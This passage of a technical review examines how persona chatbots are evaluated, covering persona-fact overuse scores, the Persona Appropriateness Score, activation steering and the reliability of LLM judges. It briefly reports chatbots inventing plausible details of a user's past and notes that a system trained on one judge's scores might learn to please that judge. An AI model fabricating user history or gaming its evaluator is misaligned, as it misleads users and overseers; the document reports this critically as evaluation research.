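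Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 for overuse of persona facts. The average overuse scores were 0.61 for Gemma, 0.68 for ChatGPT, 0.76 for Llama 3 and 0.77 for Mistral. Removing the earlier conversation raised overuse, so tests that show a model only one message may exaggerate the problem. Prompting the models to reason step by step or revise their own replies reduced overuse by at most 0.09 in ChatGPT and Llama 3, but mostly increased it slightly in Mistral and Gemma. Kim and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against human scores, but they did not test whether people find replies with high overuse scores unnatural.

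### Adding facts that do not fit

Shin, Lee and Lim used the same score in a more controlled experiment. A chatbot that chooses persona facts well should write much the same reply even if its persona also contains irrelevant facts, so they kept the conversation the same and varied the persona. They gave the model either no persona, just the facts that matched the topic of the last message, those facts plus one irrelevant fact, or the whole persona. Some messages matched none of the facts, so the best reply to them would normally leave the persona out.

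They tested GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and three older, smaller models: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek chat model. Besides PersonaChat, they used MBTI-S2Conv, in which the personas are longer descriptions and the chatbot comforts someone with a problem. The table gives averages over the four models. The consistency score is the one Lin and colleagues introduced.

| Persona given to the model | Overuse, PersonaChat | Consistency score, PersonaChat | ROUGE-L, PersonaChat | Overuse, MBTI-S2Conv |
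|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Messages that match no persona fact* | | | | |
| None | 0.598 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.344 |
| One irrelevant fact | 0.822 | 0.517 | 0.096 | 0.527 |
| All facts | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.091 | 0.616 |
| *Messages that match a persona fact* | | | | |
| None | 0.666 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.858 |
| Matching facts only | 0.753 | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.866 |
| Matching facts and one irrelevant fact | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.094 | 0.878 |
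| All facts | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.093 | 0.890 |

Average overuse rose every time the researchers added irrelevant facts. The only exception among the individual models was DeepSeek, whose overuse fell from 0.849 to 0.842 on MBTI-S2Conv messages that matched a fact. GPT-4.1 did no better than the small models. When given the whole persona and a PersonaChat message that matched none of it, GPT-4.1 scored 0.938 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.940. The published GPT-4.1 results for MBTI-S2Conv messages that matched no fact are an accidental copy of the four-model averages. Calculating GPT-4.1's scores from those averages and the other three models' scores gives about 0.28, 0.47 and 0.67, so its overuse rose there too.

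The increases in score are more informative than the scores themselves, since models scored about 0.6 on PersonaChat even without a persona. This was partly because the earlier conversation had already revealed some of the facts. Of 2,100 replies that Llama 3.1 wrote without a persona, only 504 contained no persona information. Replies also became longer as the persona grew, from about 56 to 71 tokens on average for PersonaChat messages that matched no fact, which left more room for unrelated topics.

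The consistency score was highest when the model had all the facts, which is also when overuse was worst. A developer who chose a prompt by this score would choose the one that produced the most irrelevant talk. Two other measures, which compare the reply's words or their meanings with the persona, were also highest when the model had all the facts, except for word overlap on MBTI-S2Conv messages that matched a fact, where long replies diluted the overlap. ROUGE-L and other measures of similarity to a reference reply hardly changed on PersonaChat. On MBTI-S2Conv messages that matched no fact, ROUGE-L fell only from 0.163 to 0.146 as overuse rose.

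Shin, Lee and Lim suggest that training rewards models for satisfying every condition in a prompt, so the models treat persona facts as instructions. Their prompt may have encouraged this, since they told the model to maintain its persona and allowed it to refer to the persona facts, but never told it to leave out facts that didn't fit.

### The Persona Appropriateness Score

Shin, Lee and Lim propose the Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS) to penalise both overuse and underuse of persona facts. It compares the topics of the reply with those of the other speaker's last message. GPT-4o labels the topics in each text, and software converts the labels into shares that add up to 1. Only topics that occur in the personas count. A text that touches none of them goes into an extra category called the dummy topic.

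Let $P$ be the shares for the message, $R$ the shares for the reply and $M$ the average of the two. The score for one reply is

$$\text{PAS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{D(P \,\|\, M) + D(R \,\|\, M)}{2}}, \qquad D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_t P_t \log_2 \frac{P_t}{M_t}$$

where $t$ runs over the topics. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares departs from another. The square root as a whole is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It is 0 when the message and the reply have the same shares and 1 when they have no topic in common.

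Suppose the message is entirely about hobbies, while the reply is half about hobbies and half about tattoos. The shares are then $P = (1, 0)$ and $R = (0.5, 0.5)$, and their average is $M = (0.75, 0.25)$. The two divergences are

$$D(P \,\|\, M) = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 0.415$$

$$D(R \,\|\, M) = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} \approx 0.208$$

and the score is

$$\text{PAS} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.415 + 0.208}{2}} \approx 0.44$$

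The published formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. It must be 2, because with natural logarithms no score could fall below about 0.17, and Shin, Lee and Lim report one of 0.049. The same calculation gives these scores for other replies to the message about hobbies:

| Topics of the reply | PAS |
|---|---|
| Hobbies only | 1 |
| Half hobbies, half tattoos | 0.44 |
| A third each on hobbies, tattoos and work | 0.32 |
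| Tattoos only | 0 |
| None of the persona topics | 0 |

To score a whole chatbot, the researchers average PAS separately over messages that match a persona fact ($a$) and messages that don't ($b$), then take the harmonic mean:

$$\text{overall PAS} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two averages. A chatbot that never touched on its persona could get $b = 1$ but would get $a = 0$. Its ordinary average would then be 0.5, but its harmonic mean would be 0.

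With the whole persona and an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 scored 0.049 on PersonaChat. This score is the harmonic mean of two averages and can't be lower than the smaller one, so one of them must have been 0.049 or less. That was probably the average for messages that match no persona fact, since the three small models averaged 0.42 on messages that match one. Llama 3.1 apparently brought up its persona in nearly every reply where it had no reason to.

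### Where the score goes wrong

A score that considers only topics can penalize a good in-character reply and reward an irrelevant one, as the example of the baker in the seaside town shows. In PANDA's scheme, the two dogs are a possession, the night work is an occupation and the inability to swim is a characteristic. The question about a free Saturday concerns hobbies or plans, which are not among the baker's topics, so it would go into the dummy category. The plain suggestion of a walk and lunch would score 1 and the remark about loaves would score 0, which is reasonable. But the good in-character reply, about walking the dogs on the beach after a night shift, would also score 0, because it mentions a possession and an occupation. A reply about the price of guitars would score 1, because it falls outside the baker's topics.

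The guitar result follows from the researchers' deliberate choice to measure use of the persona rather than relevance in general. A developer therefore needs a separate test of whether a reply is relevant. They also need to test whether it agrees with the persona, because a reply can be on topic and still contradict the persona's facts.

PAS also measures a reply only against the last message. If someone asked about tattoos two messages ago and has since moved on to knitting, a reply that returns briefly to the tattoos loses points. A reply that answers the question and then introduces a new subject also loses points, although strangers getting to know each other often do this. Shin, Lee and Lim acknowledge that a natural reply need not stay on the last message's topic. Scoring the human replies in PersonaChat with PAS would show how often it penalises ordinary conversation.

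The researchers tested PAS on replies to inputs that should cause overuse or underuse of persona facts. When they removed the matching facts and kept only the irrelevant ones, PAS changed by 48%, compared with 3% to 6% for three other measures. This test is rather easy because they changed the persona's topics, which are what PAS measures. They also ran two studies of agreement with human judgment, which is a better test.

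In one, ten student volunteers each rated 50 PersonaChat replies from 1 to 5 for appropriate persona use. In the other, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 100 replies on a three-point scale. The table gives each measure's correlation with the ratings.

| Measure | 500 replies, one rating each | 100 replies, three ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| PAS | 0.093 | 0.155 |
| Overuse score | −0.028 | −0.197 |
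| Consistency score | 0.026 | −0.054 |
| Similarity in meaning to the persona | 0.010 | −0.235 |
| Word overlap with the persona | −0.043 | 0.028 |

PAS had the highest correlation in the larger study, but it was only 0.093, which means PAS accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. The result is statistically significant ($p = 0.038$), but if none of the five measures were related to the ratings, at least one would still reach this level about one time in six. In the smaller study, the correlation for PAS was not significant ($p = 0.123$).

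Shin, Lee and Lim emphasise that only PAS correlated positively with human judgment both times. However, a good overuse score should correlate negatively, because a higher score indicates a worse reply. PANDA's older score did so both times, and in the smaller study its correlation was stronger than that of PAS. The clearest result in that study was that people tended to find persona use less appropriate in replies closer in meaning to the persona ($p = 0.019$), which supports the case against rewarding such closeness.

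Poor ratings may explain some of these low correlations. The volunteers' five-point scale scored some replies differently from PAS. A reply that rightly left out the persona could earn only 4, while PAS would give it the maximum. A reply that used only unsuitable facts got 1 and one that left out a suitable fact got 2, while PAS would give both 0. In the smaller study, the three workers barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.155. By a standard correction for unreliable ratings, even a perfect measure could have reached a correlation of only about 0.6. PAS was still far below that, so it isn't accurate enough to judge individual replies.

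### Suppressing irrelevant facts

The same researchers also used activation steering to reduce overuse. They ran a model on each prompt twice, once with the whole persona and once with only the matching facts. They averaged the difference in activations at the end of the prompt to get a steering vector for the irrelevant facts, and subtracted it. Averaged over the three small models, overuse on PersonaChat fell from 0.858 to 0.652 and PAS rose from 0.157 to 0.377. Most of the PAS gain probably came from messages that match no persona fact, because PAS rose only from 0.422 to 0.441 on messages that do match one.

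A prompt with the whole persona is longer and contains more facts, so the difference might have reflected length rather than irrelevance. To check this, the researchers repeated the matching facts until the two prompts were about equally long. Steering then reduced overuse just as much. The improvement in PAS is less convincing, because the researchers chose the steering's strength and position partly to maximise PAS on other data from the same collections.

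The human comparisons are therefore more informative. Three annotators compared replies written with and without steering, under four kinds of prompt and on both datasets, and the majority decided each pair. The table gives the steered replies' win rates. Annotators judged coherence by whether a reply fit the conversation, responded appropriately to the last message and sounded natural, so coherence here includes relevance.

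| Kind of prompt | Appropriate persona use: PersonaChat, MBTI-S2Conv | Coherence: PersonaChat, MBTI-S2Conv |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.60 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.64 |
| Breaking the task into parts | 0.74, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.66 |
| Revising a first reply | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.58, 0.62 |

Each win rate comes from only 50 pairs, so it must reach 0.66 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only eight of the sixteen do. The lowest, 0.58, means 29 wins out of 50, and a result at least that lopsided would occur about a third of the time if the annotators had no preference. But all sixteen win rates favour steering. Pooled, steering won 270 of 400 comparisons for appropriate persona use and 255 of 400 for coherence, which would happen very rarely by chance. For these models, suppressing irrelevant persona facts made replies fit the conversation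 better, though the size of the benefit for any one kind of prompt is uncertain.

### Choosing facts before writing

An alternative is to select a persona fact before writing the reply. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* trains a model to pick the single most suitable fact, or answer that it needs none, and then write a reply with that fact highlighted. This method scored better on consistency and similarity to a reference reply than choosing a fact at random or highlighting nothing, but those measures can't show whether a fact belonged in the reply.

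In one of its examples, the other speaker, a vet who has a dog, says that they live in Florida and that there are lots of doctors there. The chatbot's character works in healthcare, but the reply is "I love florida. By the way, I have a dog named pedro." The dog has some connection to the earlier conversation but hardly any to the last message. Both annotators gave the reply full marks for persona consistency, while for coherence one gave it 3 out of 3 and the other 2. GPT-4o mini's reply mentioned the character's healthcare job instead. Both annotators gave it full marks for coherence but only 2 out of 3 for persona consistency, perhaps because it added that the character worked in administration.

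Another approach is to give each persona fact a weight that depends on the situation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, calculate the weight of fact $i$ as

$$I_i = \log \frac{\Pr(G \mid \text{all facts})}{\Pr(G \mid \text{all facts except } i)}$$

where $G$ is the reply that the model writes when it has the whole persona. If removing a fact would make that reply much less likely, the fact gets a large weight, and the model then favours words that reflect it. This measures how much a fact influenced the reply, not whether it should have. If the model has already brought tattoos into an answer about knitting, removing the tattoo fact would make that answer much less likely. The method would then give tattoos a large weight and could make the overuse worse.

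### Evidence from stored user facts

A related problem arises when a chatbot remembers facts about its user, rather than about its own character, and has to decide which of them suit the current message. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asks questions unrelated to the user's stored interests and uses a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how well replies avoid needless personal references. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 without any memory, since it had no stored facts to mention. It scored 77.6 with a simple system that retrieves stored records, and 38.0 with a more elaborate memory system called MemU.

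The memory systems almost always retrieved something, and even for unrelated questions they retrieved many records, most of them only slightly similar to the question. A stricter similarity threshold would exclude those records, but not the closer matches retrieved for Hu and colleagues' "baiting" questions, which seem to concern the user's interests but don't. The records MemU retrieved for baiting questions had an average similarity to the question of about 80%. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made the assistant worse at using relevant memories. Selecting persona facts by topic could fail in the same way, because a question can share a topic with a fact and still give no reason to mention it.

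A simple instruction may help more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested in *BenchPreS* whether models apply a user's stored preferences to formal letters. A user might like jokes, emojis and the nickname "Rambo", none of which belongs in a letter to an insurance agent, while a preference for bold formatting might be fine. The researchers measured overuse by the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applied, and underuse by the share of suitable ones, where a low share meant more underuse. They then repeated the test with an instruction to use only preferences that suited the task.

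| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied: before, after | Suitable preferences applied: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86%, 13% | 89%, 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61%, 41% | 88%, 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53%, 14% | 88%, 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41%, 22% | 87%, 87% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. This was broadly true across the ten models they tested, but these four applied nearly the same share of suitable preferences and widely different shares of unsuitable ones. The instruction also removed most of Gemini's and Claude's errors with little downside, which weakens the argument that overuse is a fundamental bias that prompting can barely reduce. The prompts in Shin, Lee and Lim's comparison asked for reasoning or revision, but none told the model to leave out unsuitable facts. It remains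 to be tested whether such an instruction works as well for a chatbot's own persona in casual conversation.

Formal letters are easier to judge than small talk. Yoon and colleagues chose situations with clear conventions, and three of the researchers agreed unanimously on 94% of the candidate preferences and discarded the rest. Small talk has no such conventions, which may be why the Mechanical Turk workers disagreed so much about appropriate persona use.

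A letter can follow an unsuitable preference, such as one for jokes, and still include everything the recipient needs. Yoon and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how fully each letter achieved its purpose. With the preferences in memory, Gemini's average fell from 4.86 to 3.75 and Claude's from 4.64 to 4.18. DeepSeek applied more unsuitable preferences than Claude, but its average stayed at 4.73.

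## Language models as judges of persona dialogue

Yoon and colleagues relied on a language model to judge their letters, as many recent studies of persona chatbots do. An LLM judge can score thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few dozen, and it can follow written criteria, which neither BLEU nor a contradiction detector can. How far its scores can be trusted depends on what its prompt contains and how often it agrees with people, especially about bad replies.

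### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt usually contains the reply, some or all of its context, and a rubric that describes what each score means. The judge can't detect a conflict with context it wasn't given. *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that play a character in very long conversations, using a memory that stores events both as plain facts and as the character would interpret them. The judge, GPT-5.1, received the character's profile, the user's question, a reference reply and the chatbot's reply, but not the conversation. If the user had said earlier that they sold their car and the chatbot suggested a drive, this judge could detect the conflict only if the reference reply revealed the sale.

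*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that give emotional support over many months. GPT-4o judged how accurately each chatbot recalled the user's past. When the chatbots had no record of earlier sessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.95 out of 5 and Phi-3 Medium 2.90, while GPT-4o, also tested as a chatbot, scored 1.84 and Mistral Small 1.42. Chen and colleagues explain that the higher-scoring models invented plausible experiences for the user. A model judging faithfulness therefore needs the full record and an instruction to check the reply against it.

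A judge of relevance, like USR's classifier, may do better without the persona, which is a reason to make a separate call for each quality. Separate calls may also keep a low score for one fault from lowering the next score. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) used separate judges for naturalness and coherence, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a rubric in which the judge gives four scores together, each with a short reason. Neither study ran the same judge both ways, so they don't show how much separate calls help. Separate calls take more computation, since the model has to process the conversation again each time.

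The simplest way to get a score is to read the number that the judge writes. A finer method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before it writes one:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability of the score $k$, rescaled so that the five probabilities add up to 1. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the average is 3.9, while the written score would most likely be 4. The average can therefore distinguish two replies that would both get a written 4. Calculating it requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. The average also adds little if the judge writes its reasons first, because once it has written reasons for a 4, any other score is very unlikely.

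### A sample rubric

The rubric below scores each quality from 0 to 2.

| Quality | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does not address the last message | Stays on the subject but answers only part of the message | Answers the message |
| Coherence | Contradicts itself or makes no sense | Mostly makes sense, but one step does not follow | Makes sense throughout |
| Faithfulness | Contradicts the conversation, a persona fact or a supplied fact | Is hard to reconcile with one of these | Agrees with all of them |

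The prompt should also tell the judge not to mark a reply down on any criterion for joking, sounding gloomy or leaving out persona facts, and to accept new details that don't conflict with the context. It should require the judge to quote the words a reply contradicts before giving it a 0 for faithfulness, so that a person can check the verdict quickly.

The replies from the seaside example can serve as a first test, because each of the four bad ones should lose points on only one quality.

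Published rubrics often combine different qualities in one score. King and Flanigan's coherence scale starts at one point, then adds one if each message follows logically from those before it and another if the messages together lead towards solving the user's problem. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show which condition the chatbot failed. Zhang and colleagues' "logical quality" requires reasoning that addresses the question, but also strictly penalises neutral answers of the "on one hand" kind. A chatbot that faithfully plays a cautious character could therefore lose points for logic.

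### PersonaEval

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a model can't judge how well a chatbot plays a character unless it can tell which character is speaking. They show the model two consecutive turns from a human-written dialogue and tell it who spoke first. The model must then identify the second speaker, usually from four characters with written profiles. It gives each character a probability, and the character with the highest probability counts as its answer.

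Most of the questions (26,208) come from the 771 novels used in CoSER. Another 1,658 come from Chinese screenplays, and 699 come from a *Wired* video series in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert. For the *Wired* questions, the model has to identify the level.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. For the novels and screenplays, they chose wrong answers whose profiles were similar to the right one. They also dropped very short replies and every question where the model Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. This reduced more than 110,000 questions to 28,565, so the results describe difficult cases rather than typical dialogue. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

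| Model | Right answer ranked first | Right answer in first two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |

Twenty volunteers, half of them undergraduates and half PhD students, averaged 90.8%. They answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence, so DeepSeek-R1 compares worse with them than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues expect that people would do better on a random sample. That is plausible for novels, where the volunteers were right 93% of the time. On the three screenplay questions they were right only 60% of the time, about the same as Gemini's 60.3% on all the screenplay questions. Three questions are too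 few to support a firm conclusion, but 45 of the 50 came from novels, so the 90.8% average mostly reflects how well people do on English fiction.

A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made a typical mistake when identifying who was replying to Harry Potter. Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and the next speaker tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. The obvious inference is that Ron is replying, but the model gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron 10%, because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on the style of a line, whereas people work out who is talking to whom.

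The test also contains mistakes. Some questions list the same character twice, as "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn", which can split the model's probability between them. In an example from *A Storm of Swords*, the marked answer is Tywin Lannister, although Zhou and colleagues explain in their analysis that the speaker must be Tyrion. The filter would tend to keep such errors, since Qwen-max would usually have low confidence in a wrongly marked answer. If 5% of the original answers were wrong and nearly all of those questions survived, they would make up about a fifth of the final test. The human results suggest that the real share is much smaller, because people could not have matched wrong answers so often. Even so, such errors may account for part of the models' shortfall.

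### Effects of training and reasoning

ByteDance's Doubao models did worse after fine-tuning on role-play data, although a general upgrade from one generation to the next improved their results. CoSER-8B, a role-play model that Wang and colleagues had trained on dialogue from the same novels, couldn't follow the test's instructions well enough to produce usable answers.

Training a model to reason at length before answering often raised its score substantially. QwQ-32B, which learned to do this through reinforcement learning, scored 54.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.7%. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only 41.4%. But the reasoning model o3-mini scored only 41.7%, well below GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage.

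Zhou and colleagues also tried two ways of improving a judge without training it. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped both models they tested, but the gains levelled off by five examples. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, which suggests that the errors were systematic.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Accuracy doubled between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models have improved considerably since, so 69% is best read as a result for 2025 judges.

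### Whether a low score disqualifies a judge

A judge doesn't need to be able to identify the speaker to assess relevance and coherence, although Zhou and colleagues treat this ability as a necessary condition for judging role-play. The prompt for an ordinary judge labels the speakers, so the judge doesn't have to guess who they are. The remark about loaves doesn't answer a question about Saturday, and the sentence about Sundays makes no sense, whichever character says them.

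A low score is more worrying for faithfulness. A judge has to connect the advice to take the car with an earlier message, and keep track of who sold the car, to see that the advice conflicts with the conversation. Gemini made its mistake about Ron by giving too little weight to the previous turn. A judge that puts style first when rating persona consistency might also pass a reply that matches the persona's style but contradicts a persona fact.

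PersonaEval scores may also be a poor guide to which model makes the best judge. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge scenes in which chatbots played ordinary people, with personas drawn from blogs. Qwen3-32B's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.669, Mistral Small's at 0.484 and DeepSeek-R1's at 0.330. Yet DeepSeek-R1 came second on PersonaEval, far ahead of Qwen3-235B (48.8%), a much larger model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. This evidence is tentative because PersonaArena may have used a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 as its judge. Still, it is safer to test a judge on the kind of ratings it will give.

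### Checks against human ratings

Several studies from 2026 compared their judges' scores with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues' dual-memory study is the closest to persona dialogue. King and Flanigan had the open model Gemma 4 rate conversations with coding assistants, which had no persona. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested how two small, locally run models scored GPT-2's answers to general questions. GPT-2 is a weak model from 2019.

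| Study | Judge | Sample rated by people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Replies to 200 questions, two annotators | r = 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30 support dialogues, for two versions of a chatbot | weighted kappa 0.57 and 0.19 |
| King and Flanigan | Gemma 4 31B | 360 coding dialogues | weighted kappa 0.70 (naturalness), 0.51 (coherence) |
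| Tiwari | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 300 short answers, nine raters | r = 0.275 and 0.340 |

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales, and it counts a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues' result is the strongest. The two annotators correlated with each other at 0.88, and GPT-5.1 agreed with each of them almost as well. However, each figure is an average over four qualities, so it could hide a weak result on one. The annotators also received the same material as GPT-5.1, which didn't include the conversation. Neither they nor GPT-5.1 could have caught a reply that contradicted an earlier message unless the reference reply revealed the contradiction. Because they share this limitation, the correlation can't reflect it.

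King and Flanigan's judge, Gemma 4, was better at ranking systems than at scoring single dialogues. The study compared twelve combinations of model and software, focusing on pairs that people had rated significantly differently. Gemma 4 agreed with the human ranking on all 42 of these pairs for naturalness and on 43 of 51 for coherence. The eight coherence errors matter because these were the easier pairs, where people had seen a clear difference.

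Tiwari had each judge score every answer three times from 0 to 100. Llama 3 gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 did so for 92.3%. This consistency doesn't show that the scores were accurate, since a judge that gave every answer 70 would be perfectly consistent. On average, Llama 3 scored the answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5 scored them almost 10 points higher. Subtracting each judge's average excess would bring its scores closer to people's but wouldn't change their correlation with people's scores.

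The human raters correlated with one another at an average of 0.967, so inconsistency among them is unlikely to explain the low agreement. Agreement also depended on the task: Llama 3 reached 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics. These are small, old models, and the result doesn't apply to GPT-5.1, but it does show that getting the same score again is no evidence that the score is right.

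### How high agreement can hide missed failures

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as people in 70% of cases for the chatbot version that received the user's whole history, and in 86.7% for the version that retrieved selected sessions. Yet kappa was 0.57 for the first version and only 0.19 for the second. They explain that people had given most dialogues top marks, which lowers kappa, and conclude that the judge still agreed with people reasonably well. The explanation is sound, but the sample had too few poor dialogues to show whether the judge would notice one.

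An invented example makes the problem clearer. A person and a judge each mark 200 replies as relevant or irrelevant, and each passes 180.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Person fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 replies, or 85%. But two people who each passed 90% of replies at random would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, so

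$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

The judge catches only 5 of the 20 bad replies, and 15 of the 20 replies it rejects are good. A judge that passed every reply would catch no bad ones but would agree with the person more often, in 90% of cases.

The averages give no warning, because the person and the judge both report that 10% of replies are irrelevant. The trouble comes when a developer uses this judge to measure the effect of a persona. Suppose the persona doubles the number of irrelevant replies from 20 to 40. If the judge still catches a quarter of them and still fails one in twelve good replies, it will fail

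$$40 \times \frac{1}{4} + 160 \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 23$$

replies. The true rate has gone from 10% to 20%, but the judge's has only gone from 10% to about 12%. With a perfect judge, a developer would need about 200 replies from each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. With this judge, it would take more than 5,000.

A validation study should therefore report how many bad replies the judge caught and how many good ones it failed, as well as overall agreement. When bad replies are rare, researchers can add deliberately damaged ones, such as the remark about loaves. They should report those results separately, because deliberate faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

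### Order and length

Order bias mainly affects side-by-side comparisons, and the remedy described earlier is to show each pair in both orders. Scoring replies one at a time avoids this problem, but order can still matter if the prompt lists several options, which is why Zhou and colleagues shuffled the characters.

A common worry about LLM judges is that they favour longer replies. Tiwari found little sign of this. Length correlated with Llama 3's scores at 0.091, with Qwen2.5's at −0.108 and with people's at 0.159. To remove its influence, Tiwari calculated the partial correlation

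$$r_{JH \cdot L} = \frac{r_{JH} - r_{JL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{JL}^2)(1 - r_{HL}^2)}}$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $H$ is the human score and $L$ is the length. The correlation with people went from 0.275 to 0.265 for Llama 3 and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen2.5, so length explained almost none of the disagreement.

However, the answers averaged only 130 characters and none exceeded 365, so the judges may still prefer long replies when the difference in length is greater. This matters for personas because Shin, Lee and Lim found that replies tend to get longer as the persona grows. The simplest precaution is to compare replies of similar length. An adjustment like Tiwari's can show how far length accounts for a result, but not whether the extra words were useful.

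### A judge's preference for its own writing

A model may favour text that resembles its own. This could have affected Chen and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o judged the dialogues, played the user in them and was also one of the chatbots. With the user's history available, it gave its own replies a perfect 5.00 on all three qualities. These scores may be deserved, and without the history it gave itself a lower memory score than it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the human check covered only dialogues with Mistral Small, so it can't show whether GPT-4o favoured its own replies.

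The usual remedy is to add a judge from another developer. Zhang and colleagues had a special reason to do this because they had trained their best system with GPT-5.1's scores as the reward, so it might have learned to score well with that judge in particular. They report more than 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it compares each system's average scores, not the scores of single replies. If one judge gives two replies 3 and 5 and the other gives them 5 and 3, both average 4 and the formula yields 100%. The formula yields 89% even when it compares GPT-5.1's scores for the best system with its scores for a chatbot with no memory.

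The averages are more informative. The best system beat the chatbot without memory by about 0.40 points under both judges, so its advantage doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-5.1's scoring. However, GPT-5.1's averages for the sample of 200 questions are identical to its averages for the full test in all twelve published cases, so the two judges may not have scored the same questions. The comparison also can't show whether a judge scores its own writing higher, because a third company's model wrote all the replies.

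Two judges can also share errors. Tiwari's judges correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either did with people. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with even a small human sample.

PersonaArena uses a larger panel, in which DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small each score a scene on eight qualities, and the system averages their scores. If the scores differ strongly, each model has to justify its score with evidence from the scene, and GPT-4o mini makes the final decision. The panel's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.683, only slightly higher than Qwen3-32B's 0.669.

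Shi and colleagues write that the panel agreed better with people on all eight qualities, but in their results it was best on only four. On behavioural coherence it reached 0.419, well below Qwen3-32B's 0.542, so adding weaker judges seems to have lowered that score. Using a panel doesn't rule out self-preference either, because two of its members, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, were also among the chatbots it judged.

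### When one quality affects another's score

People who like one thing about a chatbot may rate everything else about it more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. An LLM judge might do the same. Chen and colleagues found that when Mistral Small could retrieve earlier sessions, its score rose from 1.42 to 4.90 for memory, from 2.53 to 4.90 for emotional support, and from 2.84 to 4.90 for personalization.

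The rubric may be causing what looks like a halo effect. It defines emotional support as empathy explicitly grounded in the user's experiences, so a chatbot with no memory can hardly score well on it. Chen and colleagues conclude from the same scores that emotional support depends less on memory than personalization does, but the definitions overlap too much for the scores to show how far that is true.

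The obvious way to keep scores for different qualities distinct is to define each quality separately and score it in a separate call. King and Flanigan's results are encouraging, since their two judges didn't just produce the same scores. Naturalness scores depended more on which model generated the replies, while coherence scores depended more on the software that guided it. But the study had no single judge scoring both qualities for comparison, so it can't show that using separate judges kept the scores distinct.

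A more direct test is to change one quality and see whether the scores for the others change. A developer could take a hundred good replies from the baker, alter each so that it contradicts a persona fact but still answers the question, and have the judge score both versions for relevance. If the average score drops, the judge's relevance scores are affected by faithfulness, and the size of the drop measures the effect.

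## Experiments that vary the strength of a trait

Researchers can test a chatbot, as well as a judge, by changing one quality and watching the others. Activation steering suits this kind of test because the steering strength is a number that researchers can raise in small steps. In the usual experiment, one model answers the same questions at every strength, and an LLM judge scores each reply separately for the trait and for quality. Researchers use these scores to find how much of the trait the model can show before its replies get worse.

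### Where the steering vector comes from

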